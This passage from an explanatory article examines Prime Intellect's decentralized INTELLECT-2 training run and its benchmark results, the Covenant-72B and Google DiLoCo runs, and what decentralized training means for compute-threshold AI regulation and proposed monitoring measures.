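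$$\min\big(\min(\rho,\delta)\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With *δ* at 4, the term in the example changes from −100 to −4. When *ρ* is above 4, the term no longer changes with *ρ*, so its gradient is zero and the token has no influence on the update.

In the formula, *ρ* compares the current weights with those the cluster had at the start of the step, not with the older weights that produced the answer. The formula therefore does not correct for the two-step delay, and only experiments could show whether the delay did any harm.

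### Why contributors did most of the computing

If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. PRIME-RL discarded such groups and collected more rollouts until it had a full batch with nonzero advantages. This adds work for the contributors but not for the training cluster.

The amount of extra work depends on how hard the problems are. If the model solves a problem half the time, 16 attempts almost always include both successes and failures. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

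$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

so contributors would have to attempt about seven such problems to find one that is useful.

Prime Intellect also removed easy problems before training. The team had a 7-billion-parameter model try every problem eight times and says it kept only those the model solved at most 75% of the time. In an earlier test with that model, rewards had barely risen until the team filtered the problems by difficulty.

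In the main experiments, contributors' computers did roughly four times as much computation as the training cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio as 4.5 in one place and about 4 in another, and they expect it to rise as models take on harder problems, which would suit scattered computers.

### Stale rollouts and unstable models

The evidence that old rollouts do no harm comes from tests on a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues used it to repeat DeepScaleR, an existing reinforcement learning recipe, with different delays. Even when the rollouts came from weights four steps old, rewards rose about as fast as in synchronous training, which has no delay.

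DeepScaleR was a sensible choice because the recipe works. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested a range of reasoning models under uniform conditions. Of those made by applying reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, only DeepScaleR's showed robust, significant gains across benchmarks. But INTELLECT-2 is about 20 times larger, and it could use up to 32,000 tokens, while the test limited the model to 2,048. Prime Intellect also did not train a synchronous 32-billion-parameter model for comparison.

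In Jaghouar and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the smaller models trained stably, but the gradients of both 32-billion-parameter models kept growing. Another warning sign was entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In every one of these trial runs, entropy fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. Scaling down large gradients very aggressively delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

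QwQ-32B was less stable than another 32-billion-parameter model built on the same pretrained model. The researchers suspect that QwQ's earlier reinforcement learning was the cause. Training on scattered computers is a less likely cause, since other developers also reported that an upper bound like *δ* steadied their training.

Rewards for solving problems rose significantly during the run, but the model did not learn to keep to the requested length, the run's other goal, in the time available. Smaller models had made much faster progress on this. Jaghouar and colleagues don't know why, and suggest that a larger length penalty might have helped.

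### Was it better than QwQ-32B?

Prime Intellect tested INTELLECT-2 against its starting model on five benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
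| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) presents this as an improvement in mathematics and coding, and explains that further gains were hard to get from a model already trained so heavily with reinforcement learning. The company's download page for the model, *INTELLECT 2*, attributes the drop on IFEval to training only on mathematics and code.

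The improvement in mathematics is too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem. Scores also vary between runs of the same model. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists AIME 2024 results for one model that range from 60 to 80, with a standard deviation of about 6 points across 25 of the runs. If INTELLECT-2 and QwQ-32B vary as much, each would need about 60 runs to clearly distinguish a gap of 2.2 points from chance. The prompts also differed, since only INTELLECT-2 was told to think for 10,000 tokens, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that prompt format can affect scores.

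In a less favorable outside assessment, Kryś and colleagues write in a footnote that INTELLECT-2 "seems to underperform relative to its base model". They cite Hochlehnert and colleagues but give no figures, and the tables in the cited paper do not include INTELLECT-2, so the size of the shortfall and the reliability of the comparison are hard to judge. They add that the cause might be decentralized training or flaws in reinforcement learning methods more generally.

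The second explanation is plausible. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most models made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's small reasoning models were not meaningfully better than the originals. In one case, reported gains of 10 to 15% disappeared in the retest. So INTELLECT-2 shows that a 32-billion-parameter model can be trained by reinforcement learning with rollouts from strangers' computers, but not that this training improved the model.

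### After INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect had concluded that it needed a better starting model, and for INTELLECT-3 it used the base version of GLM-4.5 Air, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The technical report, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), gives scores of 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 88.0 on AIME 2025. The model beat Z.ai's own finished version of GLM-4.5 Air on every benchmark tested. This is a much better result than INTELLECT-2's, but it compares two companies' ways of training the same base model, so it doesn't show what effect the location of the computers had.

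Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reported in July that Radical Ventures had led a $130 million investment in Prime Intellect. The company said it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* describes the market for AI cloud companies as very crowded.

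Much of the company's business is now running models at scale, as contributors did for INTELLECT-2. In August 2026 it launched a coding agent, Prime Agent, which users had downloaded more than 300,000 times by October. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote the program in two weeks. The agents used over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, which ran on Prime Intellect's inference service.

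## What the runs mean for rules based on computing power

INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, far too little to trigger the rules governments have written for the most advanced AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced. INTELLECT-1 used about 1/170 of that amount, and about 1/1,700 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

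The European figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer above it can argue that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, and the Commission can also designate models itself, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The figure may also change. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the Act in May 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began that August.

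INTELLECT-2 is a different case because Prime Intellect started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Alibaba pretrained the model family behind QwQ-32B on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of which is about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

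A generous estimate for INTELLECT-2 is far lower. If all 4,096 answers in every step had run to the 32,000-token limit, and the training cluster had made an update every 22 minutes for two weeks, the cluster and the contributors together would have used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the rule's threshold. Prime Intellect released both models before the duties took effect in August 2025, so these comparisons concern scale, not whether the company complied.

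### Could decentralized training catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. (That ratio fits the top of the range. INTELLECT-1, at the bottom, was nearer 10,000 times smaller.) Decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing 5-fold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year, and closing it would take

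$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5.0 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which would mean mid-2031. This estimate depends heavily on how fast those runs grow. At 10-fold a year, they would take ten years, and at 5-fold they would never catch up.

Epoch AI doubts that the networks can gather enough chips, and uses two earlier projects to estimate how large they might become. One of them, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and twice the EU threshold. But Kryś and colleagues warn against applying that figure directly to model training, because the work is very different. If training ran at 30% of the peak, the share that Epoch AI assumes for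 data centers, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Their machines are too specialized to train language models, so the comparison is about how much investment a network can attract by paying its contributors. The same money would buy a roughly gigawatt-scale AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

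Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralized runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute, and that the current pace could last three to six years. But at the growth rate it gives, 20-fold a year, even 5,000-fold growth would take only 2.8 years, and the frontier would still be about 20 times ahead. Epoch AI's case against decentralized runs catching up this decade is therefore stronger than its wording suggests. The companies with the most chips also have little reason to train over the internet, since they can afford data centers that train models more efficiently.

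### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the company Covenant AI reported training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. That works out at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues described the run as the largest decentralized pretraining run so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and at least 70 participants contributed over the run, about 17 at a time.

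With no approved list, the run needed a defense against useless or harmful updates. A validator applied a participant's update to the model and checked whether the loss fell on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helped expose anyone who copied another participant's work. The system scaled each update so that no single update could dominate the average.

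Covenant-72B's benchmark results are close to those of centralized models with similar compute:

| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Centralized | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Centralized | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

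This is a good result for the method, but the comparison is with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B also had newer training data, including some instructions and mathematics at the end of training, which may explain part of its performance on exam questions.

The run used eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 did 16 months earlier. That is growth of about 5-fold a year, the same as the frontier's, so the run is not evidence that decentralized training is catching up. Growth of 20-fold a year would have led to a run of more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the early growth was fast partly because it started from such a small base.

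Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B. It put the effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. Lidin and colleagues report that each participant processed 30 batches of about 393,000 tokens every 20 minutes. At that rate, 17 participants would together reach about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 4,000 times slower than the data center.

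A decentralized run can cross a fixed threshold without matching the frontier, however. Covenant-72B used 1/21 of the computing power at which the EU sets its threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. A decentralized run would cross that threshold by about March 2027 if growth returned to 20-fold a year, or by early 2028 if growth were 5-fold. At those rates, one would cross California's threshold between early 2028 and mid-2029. Unless regulators raise their thresholds first, a decentralized model could exceed them years before one rivals the best models.

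### What Google did with the same idea

Google's researchers have developed DiLoCo for use by a company that owns all the chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, they trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters both on eight separate groups of chips and in the ordinary way, and the results matched at every size. Their longest comparison, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, used half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. In runs with no simulated failures, the average score on text benchmarks was 69.8 with the new method and 70.1 with ordinary training.

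Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those speeds are not far above INTELLECT-1's, and Google DeepMind says existing internet connections between data centers can roughly provide them. The method tolerated a mixture of chip generations, even though the slowest group of chips was 18% behind the fastest. It could also use spare chips for part of a run, and in one test, temporarily quadrupling the number of groups cut training time by 38%.

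All of this training spans several data centers under one owner, so a regulator would know whom to hold responsible. The methods may also help outsiders less than hoped, since a company with many sites and a stock of older chips can use them too.

### Does pooling computers spread power?

Prime Intellect's founders wanted pooled computers to counter the power of a few large companies. Kryś and colleagues see cheap, collectively owned models as a possible protection against people and countries losing economic and political influence. They also point out that decentralized methods can train on private data without moving it to a central company, which might make participants such as hospitals or car owners more willing to take part.

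But they expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can quickly adopt any technique that works, as Google has done with DiLoCo. Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting. Hardware can also limit who takes part. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to supply at least eight B200s, which are expensive Nvidia data-center chips, so only those with access to a powerful server could join.

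A more modest version of Prime Intellect's case withstands these objections. Epoch AI expects decentralized networks to produce larger open models that trail the frontier, perhaps not by much. Such models could matter a lot if companies like Meta and Alibaba stopped releasing their weights. Kryś and colleagues make the same point as a warning, because dangerous capabilities could then spread through the networks.

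### Will compute thresholds fail?

Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, begins with a problem that thresholds face wherever training takes place. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more and more small developers. If lawmakers raise it to exempt them, capable models fall below it, because developers also learn to do more with less computing power. Eighteen months after GPT-4, for example, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

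Decentralized training could also make large runs harder to detect. Some proposals would have data centers identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model, but a provider that sees only its own part of a run might not recognize it. Ball is thinking mostly of runs split among several data centers, and considers an AI version of Folding@home unlikely. Ball would rather governments build up their ability to cope with advanced AI than try to control who develops it.

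The two problems call for different answers. Spreading out the chips only makes a threshold harder to enforce, whereas better algorithms change whom it covers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even a 3-fold annual drop would weaken a fixed threshold more within a few years than anything Prime Intellect has demonstrated. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shares much of Ball's diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should act soon to keep the option of restraining AI.

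Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, told the news site Transformer that fears about decentralized training are overstated. According to its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model, even across several sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Large buildings and new fiber between them are also hard to hide.

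Google's results weaken the part about fiber, since Google's training method needs far less bandwidth than ordinary training. The part about ownership holds up better. The INTELLECT runs and Covenant-72B changed how chips communicate but did not reduce the number of chips a frontier model needs, and probably increased it, given the penalty for averaging many replicas. Barnett objects that the share of chips held by a few owners may be the wrong measure, because even if most chips stay easy to track, the rest could become numerous enough for a dangerous run.

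Kryś and colleagues argue that much of this debate conflates two different situations. In what they call distributed training, one company trains a model across its own sites, and authorities can inspect and fine that company. But if a community trains a model with no central coordinator, nobody may have the power to stop it. This worries them most for models that turn out to be dangerous. Running an open model at large scale still takes specialized chips, usually in data centers, where authorities can intervene, but a true peer-to-peer network could remove that point of control.

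No run has yet gone that far. INTELLECT-2 had its central cluster. In Covenant-72B, participants exchanged updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a validator decided which updates to use. Somebody could have stopped each run while it was in progress, but intervening afterwards would have made little difference because the developers published the weights.

These runs were also public. A project that recruits strangers has to advertise, so it is easy to find, but deciding who is responsible for it is hard. A secret run would need a large private stock of chips, which would narrow the search to Heim and Pilz's short list of owners. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect computing power, and export controls on chips, to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

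### Why reinforcement learning weakens the reassurance

Heim and Pilz's argument fits pretraining best, because pretraining favors large sites with fast connections. Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips, and Transformer warns that a shift toward it could remove some of the large facilities and fiber projects that make training easy to monitor. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, and contributors did about four fifths of the computing. If most of a frontier model's training took this form, most of its computing could happen in places that look nothing like a frontier training site. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was all highly uncertain.

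The change also affects thresholds. Ball judged that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, although lawmakers meant the bill for the next generation of frontier models. The EU's one-third rule has a similar weakness because it depends on how much computing power a modification used, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning can sometimes add a lot of ability.

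INTELLECT-2 is not an example of that, since it was barely better than QwQ-32B, if at all. Many volunteers also couldn't join a frontier run because the model would be too large for their hardware. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, ten times the combined memory of the four gaming cards that were enough to take part in INTELLECT-2. And INTELLECT-2's model updates still happened in one trusted cluster, which a regulator could inspect like any other.

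### Proposed responses

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI concludes that new training methods could let developers escape rules designed around large data centers, and that regulators must plan to detect and prevent this. Several measures under discussion would be useful even if decentralized training stayed small.

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record its history from factory to disposal, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such measures, rates a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. The time a chip takes to answer signals from known servers could also show roughly where it is, since no reply can travel faster than light. Chips already sold or smuggled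 would be much harder to register. A registry would also record who has a chip, but not what it is doing. Counters built into chips could measure that, but the survey cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use.

Barnett would go further and limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing from large cloud companies instead. That would make tracking easier but concentrate chips at the companies that Prime Intellect set out to challenge. Barnett's plan for an international halt would also restrict research on distributed training, presumably including work like Google's that is mainly about coping with broken hardware.

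Another proposal would limit the memory of clusters that governments do not monitor. With data parallelism, limiting a node's memory also limits the size of the model it can train. Barnett thinks this might be sufficient but acknowledges that tighter limits on small clusters would be more intrusive. The limit would also burden ordinary users, because running a large model takes a lot of memory too. A university that only wanted to use an open model might have to register.

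The runs have already weakened the case for a related idea, making chips that communicate slowly with any chip outside an approved group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes such chips as speculative and repeats a warning that progress in distributed training makes their long-term value doubtful. As evidence, it cites startups that have trained models of INTELLECT-1's size over the internet.

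Information sharing among cloud providers addresses Ball's point about visibility. Providers already record how much computing power and data transfer their customers use, and Transformer suggests a government program to combine these records. Kryś and colleagues agree that detection will be difficult without sharing, and say that work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads is moving too slowly. The program would cover only rented chips in countries that took part. It would also give governments a detailed view of what many law-abiding companies do with their computers, so it would need careful rules on who could see the records.

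Whistleblower protection requires no new technology. Barnett includes it in a minimum set of transparency rules, along with compulsory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It suits this problem because large runs still need skilled people, as INTELLECT-1 did, and Barnett notes that few researchers can currently advance the frontier. Employees would know about a hidden run even if no single data center looked unusual, but the protection works only if they can report the run safely and somebody has the authority to act.
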